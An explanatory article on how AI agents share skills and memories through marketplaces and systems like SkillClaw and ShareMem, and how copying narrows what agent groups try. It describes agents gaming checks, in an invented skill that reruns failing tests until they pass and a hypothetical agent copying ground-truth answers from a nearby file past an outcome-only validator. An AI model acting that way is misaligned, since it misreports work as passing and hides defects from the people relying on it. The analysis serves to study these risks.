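# Shared skill libraries and correlated behaviour among AI agents

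## Skills, memories and the stores that agents share

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads the current state of the task, decides on an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the result before choosing again. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as a loop of observation, reasoning and action. The trained language model is called the agent's base model. The software around it, which passes on instructions, manages files and runs tools, is called a harness.

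Training gives a base model general knowledge, but it rarely covers how a particular team releases its software. Agents pick up such knowledge while they work, much of it from written material. A skill is a written procedure, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent loads and follows for a kind of task. A memory is a record of past work, or a lesson drawn from it, that an agent retrieves later. The two overlap, since a lesson from past work can be rewritten as a skill. A shared store is any collection of skills or memories that several agents read from, whoever writes to it. Something learned on one job can spread through such a store and change how thousands of other agents work.

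### What a skill looks like

According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the company developed skills while working on its coding agent, Claude Code, which handled general work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that business tasks need. Anthropic launched the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. In October 2026 the company gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had founded with Block and OpenAI.

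A skill in this format is a folder. It must contain a text file named SKILL.md, with a name and short description at the top and instructions below, and it may also hold scripts and reference documents. Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, reproduce the opening of a skill that Anthropic wrote for building small web applications. It has a description, which also covers when not to use the skill, followed by five numbered steps, two of which call scripts in the same folder. Many skills are smaller. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, copied 767,430 skill folders and found that 60% contained only a single file. The median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or somewhat under a thousand words.

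An invented skill for coding agents shows the form:

```
---
name: failed-tests
description: Use when an automated test fails after a code change.
---
# Handling failed tests
1. Run all the tests after each change.
2. If a test fails, rerun it until it passes.
3. Once every test has passed, submit the change.
```

Step 2 has a good reason behind it. Some automated tests are unreliable and sometimes fail because a network was slow or a machine was busy, even though nothing is wrong with the code. Rerunning them saves programmers hours of pointless searching. But some bugs are intermittent too. For example, two parts of a program may run at the same time and do damage only when the wrong one finishes first. Suppose such a bug makes a test fail in 30% of runs. An agent that investigates the first failure has a 30% chance of catching the bug on a single run. An agent that allows itself three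 runs and accepts any pass will catch it only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Step 2 sets no limit on reruns, so eventually the test passes and the bug is released with the change. Unlike some published skills, this one is not malicious, and its author would probably defend it.

A skill affects an agent only once the agent loads it. At the start of a session, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's prompt. The model compares these with the task and opens the full file if one seems to fit. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent then treats the text as instructions and follows them with whatever access its session already has. Destefanis and colleagues point out that no compiler or type checker verifies the model's choice, so a vague description can leave a good skill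 unopened. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@skills*, argue that an agent can choose reliably only when fewer than a hundred skills are installed. They base this estimate on other people's studies of long prompts, and the company behind it offers a rival way of delivering skills. If the estimate is roughly right, two agents with the same large library can still behave differently, because one opens the relevant file and the other does not.

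### Who writes to the store

The most visible stores are public marketplaces. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, report that ClawHub hosts and reviews skills that people upload, while Skills.sh indexes files in public code repositories elsewhere. Installing a skill from either one copies its folder, and the copy and the original can then diverge. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, traced 2.2 million adoptions of skills through the edit histories on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, and found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. Skills can still spread widely through copying, and one set of web design guidelines reached 972 adopters over twelve generations of copies.

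When a company manages its skill library centrally, one administrator's edit can reach every employee's agent. Since December 2025, administrators on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans have been able to manage skills from one place and push them to every user, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*. The same release added a directory of skills built by partners such as Atlassian, Stripe and Zapier, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard*. Companies have reason to share skills this way because an agent may be able to perform a task without knowing the team's own process or what a good result looks like there, as Jones (2026) notes in *Agent Skills*, written for the foundation that now holds the standard.

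Agents can also write to a store themselves. Zhou and colleagues survey methods in which a system keeps past runs that seem worth learning from, condenses them into short lessons, stores those where other tasks can find them, or packages them as workflows and code. A standard example is Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent that kept its successful runs and built reusable programs out of them. *SoK* (2026), a review of agentic skills, describes a library that combines skills from a human community with skills that agents wrote locally, all of which can run with full access to the machine.

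The entries that agents write themselves may be poor. Li and colleagues had three agents write skills for a set of tasks, then gave those skills to agents working on the same tasks. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than for agents with no skills, partly because some of the advice was wrong but stated confidently. The agents that wrote the skills had not attempted the tasks first, so the result does not establish how well agents draw lessons from finished work. It does suggest that someone should read what agents write before others rely on it.

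The rerun rule could arrive by any of these routes. A developer tired of unreliable tests might publish it, or a company's engineering team might add it to the official library. Or an agent might rerun a failing test, see it pass, and record the trick as a lesson.

### What makes two agents act alike

Two agents may resemble each other because they run on the same base model, have the same instructions and tools, or have read the same stored content. SkillsBench, a test built by Li and colleagues, gives some idea of how much each matters. It has 87 tasks with automatic pass-or-fail checks, and the team ran every task with and without hand-picked skills on 18 combinations of model and harness.

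The harness affected the pass rate. With skills available, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of the time in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. But the skills raised the pass rate in all 18 combinations, from 33.9% to 50.5% on average. The gains ranged from 4.1 percentage points for one of Google's smaller models to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai. So the same files changed results for models that rival developers had trained separately.

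Higher pass rates do not prove that the agents worked in the same way, and the failures are better evidence on that point. The skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. When Li and colleagues read through the runs, they found that one recurring cause was a skill displacing a better strategy that the agent would otherwise have used. This is consistent with stored text pulling an agent away from its own habits. The size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain, because the benchmark's skills scored 10.1 out of 12 on the team's quality scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general.

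Agents built on the same base model will also share habits that do not come from any store. Two copies of the model might both rerun a failing test, for example, even with no skill installed. Finding out what a store adds therefore requires comparing the same agents with and without it.

Stored content can change faster than the base model. Changing a deployed model means more training and usually a new release, while a skill can be changed in a text editor. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 84,200 skills from GitHub along with 750,898 edits, about nine per skill over less than eight months. They kept only skills that had changed more than three times, and a small group of those accounted for most of the frequent revision, so a typical skill changes less often than this average suggests. But a library can still change overnight, so a team that tested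 its agents on Monday may have different agents on Tuesday, with the same model and the same version number.

Agents built on different base models can also share stored content. Anthropic counts more than 70 agent platforms that have adopted the skill format, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and engineers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI help to maintain the standard. A third of the copies that Seddik tracked between the folders of different agents had moved from one platform to another. People often copy the text without adapting it, so some skills in other agents' folders name tools that only Claude Code has. This sharing matters when a company has one vendor's model write its code and another's review it, reasonably expecting different models to make different mistakes, but connects both to the same library.

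### How many skills there are, and how few sources

The usual figure for the number of public skills is about two million. It comes from Li and colleagues, who counted 2,014,000 in a snapshot from around 30 April 2026: 1,773,213 on marketplaces, 234,896 found directly on GitHub and similar sources, and 5,891 from partners. They removed duplicates within each group but not across groups, so a skill that appears both on GitHub and on a marketplace is counted twice.

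Holzbauer and colleagues gathered skills from three marketplaces and GitHub in early 2026 and found that many platforms pointed to the same underlying repositories. Removing duplicates across the four sources cut their collection by roughly a fifth, from about 296,000 skills to 238,180. By July 2026, Destefanis and colleagues could find 3,797,117 SKILL.md files on public GitHub, but about half were exact copies of another file, leaving 1,877,981 distinct texts. Anthropic's count in October 2026 was lower, at one million published skills, with nearly 280 million installations.

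Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, built a detector that finds renamed and partly rewritten copies of skills as well as exact ones. Of 137,470 skills, 66.8% had at least one match, and 95.3% of the matching pairs had different authors. Counting each group of matching skills once left 56,043 distinct skills. Two teams may therefore have the same procedure without knowing it, even if they separately chose skills with different names from different marketplaces. People also tend to change little in the skills they copy. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) matched skills on Skills.sh with their counterparts in other people's repositories, and the texts were nearly identical in 70.3% of the 3,709 pairs.

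Downloads are more concentrated than listings. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) examined a snapshot of 40,285 skills from Skills.sh on 5 February 2026. Web search skills averaged 1,268 downloads each, while the averages for the other 19 categories ranged from 42 to 266. Web search made up 1.4% of the listings but, going by those averages, about 12% of the downloads. Category averages don't show how downloads are distributed among individual skills, but *After the Party* (2026) reports that on ClawHub the top 10% of skills received 46.93% of all downloads. The sources of copied skills are even more concentrated. Seddik found that a few source repositories account for almost all copying on GitHub, mostly because people copy whole catalogues at once.

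Downloads are weak evidence of use, since many installed skills may never be used, and these counts exclude companies' private libraries and the stores that agents write for themselves. But a popular skill could plausibly be available to a very large number of agents. Suppose the rerun rule becomes a popular skill. Coding agents at hundreds of firms, on models from several developers, now count a test as passed if it passes on the fourth attempt. At some of those firms, a second agent reviews the first agent's work with the same skill installed. Does reading from a common store make agents more alike than their base models already make them, and if so, how does that affect the checks on them?

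## How one agent's lesson reaches every other agent

A skill on a public marketplace spreads because people choose to copy it. Some newer systems instead collect records of what agents did for many users, use them to rewrite the shared skills, and automatically send the new versions to every agent. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in enough detail to trace a lesson from one agent to all the others. Their team at AMAP, Alibaba's mapping business, released the system in April 2026 for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and similar software.

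SkillClaw spares agents from solving the same problem repeatedly. In one case study, a user asks an agent to go through recent Slack messages and list everything that needs doing. The agent has the wrong port for the messaging service and gets past the errors by trial and error. That knowledge is lost when the session ends, so the next user's agent has to start guessing again. After SkillClaw revises the skill, its text includes the correct port.

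### From one session to everyone's library

SkillClaw starts by recording each session: the user's request, every action the agent took, every result or error that came back, and the final answer. The intermediate steps matter most, because a badly formatted argument or a skipped check can make a task fail without showing up in the final answer. A language model then summarizes each record in 8 to 15 sentences, accompanied by a trace of the individual steps.

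The system then groups the sessions by skill. For a skill s, the group G(s) contains every session in which any user's agent used s. Sessions that used no skill form their own group. Ma and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which the skill stays fixed while users, tasks and environments vary. Comparing the sessions in a group might reveal, for example, that a skill works on Linux machines and fails on Macs. But because every session in the group used the skill, the comparison can't reveal how the failed tasks would have gone without it.

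An agent called the evolver reads each group and then refines the skill, creates a new one for a recurring procedure, or skips the group. It is instructed to treat the skill's current text as the source of truth, keep whatever the successful sessions support, and skip the group when the evidence is weak.

SkillClaw validates updated skills at night. It picks relevant tasks from the day's records and runs them in idle user environments with both the old and the new version of the skill. A model then compares the results on overall task success and on how stable the runs were. If the new version does better, SkillClaw adds it to the shared library. Otherwise, SkillClaw keeps it on file but does not deploy it. Every agent receives the updated library the next day, with no extra work from users.

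Ma and colleagues write the whole update as

S′ = Φ(S, T)

Here S is the current set of skills, T is the collection of session records from all users, and Φ is the grouping, revising and validating that produces S′, the set every agent reads from afterwards. If each user u had a separate library, each library would have its own update, S′ᵤ = Φ(Sᵤ, Tᵤ), and a mistake in one would affect only that user. With a single S, mistakes and their corrections reach everyone. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey that draws on 124 papers, treats a changing library as part of an agent's state and each update as a learning step. On that view, one night's update is a small round of training for every agent at once, although no base model changes.

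The released software is less strict than the published design. According to the project's guide, AMAP-ML's *SkillClaw*, the server by default publishes revised skills straight to the shared store. Operators have to turn on validation by idle machines, and the sample settings require one approval and an average score of at least 0.75. The sample commands also run the server at an interval of 300, apparently seconds, so a lesson could reach a colleague's agent within minutes. OpenClaw has its own feature for turning useful work into a saved skill, with safety checks and optional approval, but it is experimental and off by default. Zhou and colleagues note that a shared library depends on controlling how updates spread as well as on their quality, though much of that control currently depends on how operators configure the software.

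### What the six-day trial found

Ma and colleagues simulated eight users over six days. The tasks came from *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 long jobs with real tools. One model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, did the users' work, wrote the revisions and validated them. The results cover four of the benchmark's six categories.

| Category | Tasks in the benchmark | Score on day 1 | Score on day 6 | Nights with new skill text | Nights when it passed |
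|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 6 | 54.01% | 60.34% | 3 | 1 |
| Search and retrieval | 11 | 22.73% | 34.55% | 5 | 1 |
| Creative synthesis | 11 | 11.57% | 21.80% | 6 | 1 |
| Safety and alignment | 10 | 24.00% | 32.00% | 5 | 3 |

Every category improved, by between 6.33 and 11.82 percentage points. The evolver proposed new text 19 times, and the validator accepted it only six times. Three of the six accepted proposals concerned the same skill, for handling failed uploads to a code repository. Most of the accepted lessons were simple, such as checking that an input file exists before trying to read it, or confirming that the working directory is set up before starting a creative task.

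A shared skill helps most when one agent has learned a fact that the others would have to discover by failing. In a smaller test, Ma and colleagues wrote three queries around common failures and ran one round of revision. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had only lacked the required path or format. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

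The main results are harder to interpret than the table suggests. On five further occasions there was no new skill text, and the validator retested the unchanged library. Two of those retests gave a higher score than before. The search score in the table rose from 30.00% to 34.55% after one, and the entire rise in the safety score, from 24% to 32%, came after the other. The three accepted safety updates were already live by then, and the safety score had stayed at 24% throughout. Those updates may have helped all along, with the earlier scores too low, or the later score may have been too high by chance.

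The reported daily figures appear to show the best score so far, since they stay identical to two decimal places until the next rise. This makes luck more likely to look like progress. Suppose an unchanged library scores four points too high half the time and four points too low the other half. A single score is right on average, but the best of six will be four points too high unless all six are low, which happens one time in 64. Ma and colleagues argue that the deployed library cannot get worse, because only improvements pass, but this is true only if the validator always picks the better version.

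Differences are harder to detect in categories with few tasks. An eight-point difference across ten safety tasks is less than one task contributes to the score. When Ding and colleagues gave four models extra skills, the changes in the social interaction score, which is based on six tasks, ranged from −48.5 to +25.1 points. The skills may have caused some of that variation, but a nightly comparison on a handful of tasks has to detect much smaller differences.

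*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of SkillClaw's revising method. The study mainly examined whether agents save unsafe habits, so half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious. The researchers then measured what share of 75 ordinary tasks each agent completed in new sessions. According to their independent judge's scores, SkillClaw's method made almost no difference on Claude Code (28.00%, against 26.67% with no skill revision) or Hermes (12.00% against 13.33%). It did worse than no revision on OpenClaw (17.33% against 24.00%) and much worse on Codex (33.33% against 60.00%). Another method, AutoSkill, beat no revision on all four. Each agent learned only from its own history, so this tested revising rather than sharing, but the gains from the six-day trial did not carry over.

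Some of the improvement in the trial might have come from revision rather than sharing. Ma and colleagues report no comparison in which the same evolver revised a separate library for each of the eight users.

### What the validator would admit

Another SkillClaw case study raises a different question about validation. The agent is given the code for SAM3, a model that finds objects in images, without documentation, and has to write a script that runs four detection cases and saves the predictions. The original agent gave up when a path was missing or the machine lacked the expected graphics hardware. The revised skill included an instruction to look for task-specific files nearby, and Ma and colleagues say this led the agent to useful files, including one named gt_boxes.json.

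In machine learning, "gt" commonly stands for ground truth, the correct answers, which in object detection are often boxes drawn around the objects. Ma and colleagues do not say what the file contained. It may have been a legitimate input, since models of this family can take boxes as prompts. Ding and colleagues designed the benchmark so that its answers enter the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished, though SkillClaw's trial ran in its own simulated setting. The reported results do not include this task's category, so the file cannot explain the gains in the table.

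If the file had held answers, the validator would have admitted the new skill. An agent with the old skill would have stopped at the missing path, while one with the new skill would have found the boxes, copied them into its predictions and finished without an error. The new skill would have won on success and stability, the two things the validator compares. SkillClaw's records would have shown the agent opening the file, but the published rule for admission covers only results, not how the agent got them. By the next day, every agent would have had the advice to search nearby for helpful files.

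On the sixth night, the evolver proposed a similar rule for search tasks, which was to look through the workspace for the real input if the expected path fails. The validator rejected it because it did not beat the existing library, but would have accepted it with a better score. The same model wrote and judged the proposals, so the validator may share the errors it is supposed to catch. Skills that people maintain on GitHub are not obviously safer in this respect, since Huang and colleagues found that verification and long-term feedback remain underdeveloped there too.

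### Sharing procedures and keeping preferences private

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) provides the best evidence that sharing itself helps. It presents ShareMem, a memory system in which agents share procedures but not their users' preferences. For example, a lesson about how to book a table can go into the common pool with a note to check dietary needs, while the needs stay in each user's own memory.

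Lessons reach the shared pool in two stages. A model first adds to, replaces or removes entries in the user's local memory. It passes on only the changes it has accepted, and the pool's manager decides separately what to do with them. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves a total of up to five lessons from the local and shared collections. It looks up preferences only in its own user's store, and these take precedence over shared lessons.

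Hu and colleagues used three benchmarks to compare ShareMem with agents that had the same kind of memory but could read only their own user's lessons. Mind2Web tests whether an agent chooses the right next action on recorded web pages, VitaBench 2.0 tests it on tasks in services such as food delivery and travel, and MemoryCode tests whether it remembers a user's coding rules. Each cell below gives the score with local memory, then the score with sharing.

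| Benchmark and measure | Qwen 3.6-27B | DeepSeek v4-flash | Gemma 4-26B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, correct steps (%) | 43.06 → 47.16 | 44.17 → 47.96 | 40.67 → 43.13 | 45.29 → 47.64 |
| VitaBench 2.0, average task success (%) | 26.93 → 29.10 | 22.57 → 25.03 | 18.33 → 19.67 | 21.88 → 23.13 |
| MemoryCode, score out of 100 | 66.41 → 69.32 | 78.37 → 78.53 | 56.24 → 57.63 | 68.07 → 69.01 |

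Agents that shared did better than agents that didn't in all twelve comparisons. The comparisons were fair because the agents without sharing were also learning. Sharing added 2.35 to 4.10 points on Mind2Web, 1.25 to 2.46 on VitaBench and 0.16 to 2.91 on MemoryCode. These gains are modest compared with what an agent gains from knowing its own user. On VitaBench, access to the user's preferences alone raised the Qwen model's score from 6.96% to 26.93%.

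On Mind2Web, sharing helped less when agents already knew the websites in their users' tasks. Hu and colleagues designed the main test so that no user had any experience of those websites, which is the most favourable case for sharing, and the average gain was 4.10 points. The gain fell to 1.30 points when about half the tasks involved a site that the user's agent already knew, and to −0.13 with nearly full coverage. A group whose members all do the same work would therefore gain little from pooling lessons, at least on this test.

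The benefit of sharing also depends on the quality of the lessons. In the main Mind2Web test, the lessons came from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with the agents' own runs, including mistakes, the advantage of sharing shrank from 4.68 points to 0.31. In a separate test, agents started with nothing and stored only runs in which they got at least half the steps right. Sharing then added between 0.7 and 3.1 points, depending on how strict the filter was. This setup looks more like a deployed system than the human demonstrations do, and in it, whether sharing helps at all depends largely on which runs are stored.

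Keeping preferences private also seems right. Hu and colleagues tried a version in which agents could see other users' preferences, labelled by user, and were told not to copy them. For all four models, this version scored lower on average than ShareMem on both benchmarks that involve preferences. Some agents still used another person's preference. For Gemma on MemoryCode, this mistake accounted for 10.69% of the failures in which the agent had seen other people's rules.

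Procedures become very uniform. In the MemoryCode test with Qwen, three groups of 20 users ended up with shared pools of 40, 17 and 1 lessons. A version that kept adding lessons without revising old ones produced between 462 and 493. The group with a single shared lesson scored 71.67, compared with 68.60 with 493 lessons. The two versions also extracted lessons differently, so pool size may not explain the whole gap. Condensing the pool saves space and seems to help performance, but it may discard approaches that different agents discovered independently.

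Sharing lessons is harder when agents run on different base models. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model a memory built from a larger model's work. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 52.2% with no memory to 50.6%. A memory built from its own work raised accuracy to 60.0%, and one built by comparing both models' attempts at the same problems raised it to 67.0%. Chang and colleagues think that stored lessons mix knowledge of the task with the habits of the model that produced them. If so, a shared store could pass one model's habits to another unless developers deliberately filter them out.

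### The rerun rule goes through the loop

Suppose a company's coding agents share a library through SkillClaw, with validation turned on. On Monday, agents working for three programmers each run a test that fails at first but passes on the second or third try. A slow network caused two of the failures, and an intermittent bug in the code caused the third. All three agents submit their changes, and the programmers are satisfied.

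Anyone who read the third trace closely could catch the mistake, because the trace contains an error message that points to the bug. But the model that writes the summaries is instructed to explain what enabled success, and in all three sessions that was rerunning the test.

The evolver then sees three successes that used the same trick. It might not turn the trick into a rule, because its instructions tell it not to add generic advice and give retry logic as an example. But the instructions make an exception for quirks of a particular environment that an agent could not be expected to discover. The evolver could easily treat a set of unreliable tests as such a quirk, and it would then add the rule to the skill.

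At night, the validator replays the three tasks. With the old skill, an agent sometimes investigates a failure, runs out of time or reports that the change isn't ready. With the new skill, all the tests eventually pass, so it looks more successful and more stable. On the third task, the old skill does worse because it leads the agent to a real bug. A task with a planted bug, scored on whether the agent finds it, would reverse the ranking. But SkillClaw draws its validation tasks from the day's work, and nobody at the company knows about this bug yet.

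On Tuesday the rule reaches every agent. A few weeks later, the bug starts corrupting customers' orders, and someone asks an agent to repair the data. That agent has no reason to open the skill for preparing code changes, so SkillClaw files the session under some other skill, and the evolver has no evidence linking it to the rerun rule. A person could still trace the rule back, because the evolver is instructed to save the old version and the evidence before each edit, but one of the software's two modes discards that history after every round.

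ShareMem would give some users more protection. A programmer who had told an agent to investigate every failed test would keep that preference, and it would override the shared lesson. But the lesson is a procedure, so it would go into the common pool, where everyone else's agent could retrieve it, including agents that had investigated failures without being told to.

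## How copying narrows what a group of agents tries

Agents can behave alike without sharing any skills or memories. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents on the same base model started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen any name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile its own code. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

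Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their base model, harness, and context (the text the agent has in front of it). When all three are similar, agents make similar choices even from a huge range of options. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, because agents will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. A shared store works against that variety by putting the same text into contexts that would otherwise differ.

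### Sixteen agents looking for one peak

Once agents can see each other's work, it is hard to tell whether they behave alike because of the model they run on or because they copy each other. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of sixteen agents, all running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, searched a 101-by-101 grid for a hidden peak. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose a cell and received a payoff from 0 to 100. It could also see all the earlier guesses and payoffs of three neighbours. The game came from a 2012 experiment with human players, so the agents could be compared with people.

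In the first round there was nothing to copy, and 7,677 of 7,680 first guesses landed on the exact centre of the grid, so a group of sixteen agents typically learned the value of one cell when it could have learned sixteen. When He and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling agents to make their first guess at random, the average payoff rose by 9.44 points. Groups found the top of the peak in 25% to 54% of games with the original prompt, depending on the difficulty of the landscape, and in 62% to 76% with the added sentence.

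In later rounds, the agents guessed within three cells of a neighbour's previous guess 77% of the time with the original prompt and 86% with the random start, compared with 54% for people. By the last round, the agents' guesses were on average only two or three cells apart. Guesses within human groups were on average 43 cells apart at the start and still 10 cells apart at the end.

Convergence makes sense once an agent has found the peak. He and colleagues also tested two conventional search algorithms, which ended up just as close together and found the top in 91% to 99% of games. The correlation between copying and payoff was 0.87 to 0.90 for these algorithms, but only 0.25 for agents with the original prompt, which suggests that those agents often moved towards a neighbour whether or not it was doing well.

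The experiment cannot show how much of the convergence came from copying, because it had no group of language-model agents that played without seeing their neighbours. Agents that run on the same model and start at the same cell might well take similar paths alone, and the measure would count that similarity as copying.

### Rogers' paradox

There is an older argument for why copying in particular should narrow a group's search. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn individually, paying a cost to find out what works now. Others copy a member of the previous generation. The argument runs as follows:

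1. Individual learning pays the same however many others do it, because the learner gets its information from the environment.
2. When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they could copy has just investigated. Copiers get fresh information without paying for it, so they do better than learners and their numbers grow.
3. When almost everyone copies, most copiers are copying other copiers. Their information may be many generations old, so they do worse than learners.

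Copying therefore spreads until copiers do exactly as well as learners. At that point, the average individual is no better off than if nobody had copied. Later researchers named this result Rogers' paradox.

A little algebra shows where the balance falls. Let *b* be the benefit of the right behaviour, *c* the share of that benefit that learning costs, *u* the chance that the environment is disturbed in a given generation, and *p* the share of the population that copies. A learner gains b(1 − c). A copier's behaviour goes back to someone who learned it τ generations ago with probability p^(τ−1)(1 − p), and the chance of no disturbance since then is (1 − u)^τ. After a disturbance, old behaviour is as likely to hurt as to help, so its expected benefit is zero. If copying is free, adding up all the possible ages gives

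gain from copying = b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

Suppose b = 1, c = 0.4 and u = 0.1. A learner gains 0.6, and the first copier in a population of learners gains 0.9. A copier's gain falls to 0.82 when half the population copies and to 0.47 when 90% do. Copiers and learners gain the same amount when five-sixths of the population copies. At that point most of the population has stopped investigating, and the average gain is still 0.6, the same as when everyone was a learner.

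*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 individuals who can each investigate, copy another individual, or copy an AI system that reflects what the whole population currently does. The AI system resembles a shared store, since everyone reads from one source built from everyone's behaviour. The population's average success is the same as it would be without copying, even when the AI system is easier to use or more reliable than other sources.

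The paradox depends on copiers who only copy. According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, a later paper on the same model, social learning raises the average if it makes individual learning cheaper or more accurate. Copying first and investigating if the copied behaviour disappoints does better than both pure copying and pure learning. An agent with a skill file can do something similar by copying a skill and then improving it. Rogers' argument is therefore a reason to worry about shared skills, but whether agents avoid the problem depends on how they copy.

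### Ten agents and 25 options

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) tested this directly in *From Solo to Social Learning*. They first used a bandit, a game in which players repeatedly choose among options, called arms, and learn the rewards of each arm only by trying it. Ten agents played 100 rounds with 25 arms, each agent playing for its own reward. The reward from each arm varied randomly around a fixed average.

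In the social groups, but not the solo groups, an agent could look at one peer's last choice and payoff before choosing an arm. Both kinds of group ran on the same base model and faced the same payoffs, so the difference between their results measures the effect of access to peers. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round to think, and one that ran out before choosing earned nothing.

Peers' results were useful: a simple algorithm that chose between its own estimates and its peers' results earned 25.7 more reward over the 100 rounds than a similar algorithm playing alone. The language models did not get this benefit. The table compares social groups with solo groups and gives standard errors for differences in reward.

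| Model | Reward per round at equal token cost | Total reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9% |

Only GPT-OSS's drop in reward per token was statistically significant after Jha and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. For the other two models, the safest reading is that seeing peers increased token use and brought no clear gain.

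When a GPT-OSS agent used a copied arm and had something of its own to compare it with, the copied arm was better 93.2% of the time. But the GPT-OSS groups soon settled on far fewer arms than the solo groups used, and the Qwen groups also used fewer for much of the game. Because the payoffs never changed, copied information could not go out of date the way it does for snerdwumps. The danger was that a group would settle on a good arm without trying a better one.

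Agents also spent many tokens deciding whether and whom to copy. Qwen's social agents managed to choose an arm in only 81.0% of rounds, compared with 98.1% for its solo agents.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems, applying each fix to solo and social groups alike. To force independent search, they blocked copying on a random 15% of turns and made the agent choose an arm it had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS's social agents then used about 1.3 more distinct arms, but still did not reliably beat solo agents. Forced search raised reward per round by 1.03 for Ministral's solo agents but only 0.33 for its social agents, perhaps partly because it made the social agents run out of tokens more often. Reserving half the tokens for the final choice solved Qwen's problem of unfinished turns, but it didn't give social groups a reliable advantage either. Too little exploration was therefore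 only part of the problem. The agents also seem to have been bad at weighing what they had copied against what they had found themselves.

Trying fewer options did not always reduce reward. In a version with effectively unlimited arms, all three models discovered fewer arms independently when they could see peers. GPT-OSS still earned 0.82 ± 0.47 more per round in social groups when payoffs stayed fixed. This advantage shrank to 0.05 when payoffs changed every 25 rounds and disappeared when they changed every 10. These estimates are noisy, but the pattern is what Rogers would have predicted, since copied information is less useful when payoffs change quickly.

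In a separate test, agents could share eight written procedures for scheduling jobs but could not revise them. Social groups did better than solo agents when the solo agents had to keep the procedure they started with, but most of that advantage disappeared once solo agents could obtain any of the eight. Sharing had helped by distributing procedures that some agents could not otherwise get. ShareMem's gains on Mind2Web shrank similarly when users already knew the websites.

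### Five agents revising their skills

In the main experiment, agents could write skills, revise them and copy them from each other. Jha and colleagues used IFBench, a test in which every answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. They ran groups of five agents on two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, with six groups per condition. All five agents in a group started with the same skill file and learned for 49 rounds.

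In each round, an agent could revise a skill, retest one or leave its library alone. To revise a skill, the agent used a program called OpenEvolve to propose a new version and score it on 100 training examples. Agents in social groups could instead copy the skill that a peer had just used, along with its training score. Each agent then chose any skill in its library and used it on a task. Jha and colleagues measured accuracy on 200 examples that the agents had never seen.

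The study compared the groups at equal token use, counting every token that any agent used, including those used in the search behind each copied skill. Without this rule, a social group could look more efficient just because it stopped searching early. The accuracy figures in the table are social accuracy minus solo accuracy, in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
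| Share of rounds that social agents spent copying | 35.9% | 8.4% |
| Accuracy averaged over learning | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
| Accuracy after 49 rounds | −0.58 ± 0.88 | +0.95 ± 1.15 |
| Accuracy at equal token cost | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Lineages in use at the end, social groups | 1 | 2.33 |
| Lineages in use at the end, solo groups | 4.83 | 5 |

Copying did not clearly raise or lower accuracy. GLM's social groups found useful skills sooner, but its solo groups had almost caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's social groups used about a third fewer learning tokens, partly because copying a skill avoids the 100-example test that every revision requires.

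The lineage counts changed much more. A lineage here contains every skill that descends from one agent's first revision of the starting file. Five solo agents are almost certain to finish with five lineages because they cannot copy from each other. In GPT-OSS's social groups, all five agents finished with skills from a single lineage, although nobody had told them to agree. GLM's agents copied far less often but still lost more than half their lineages.

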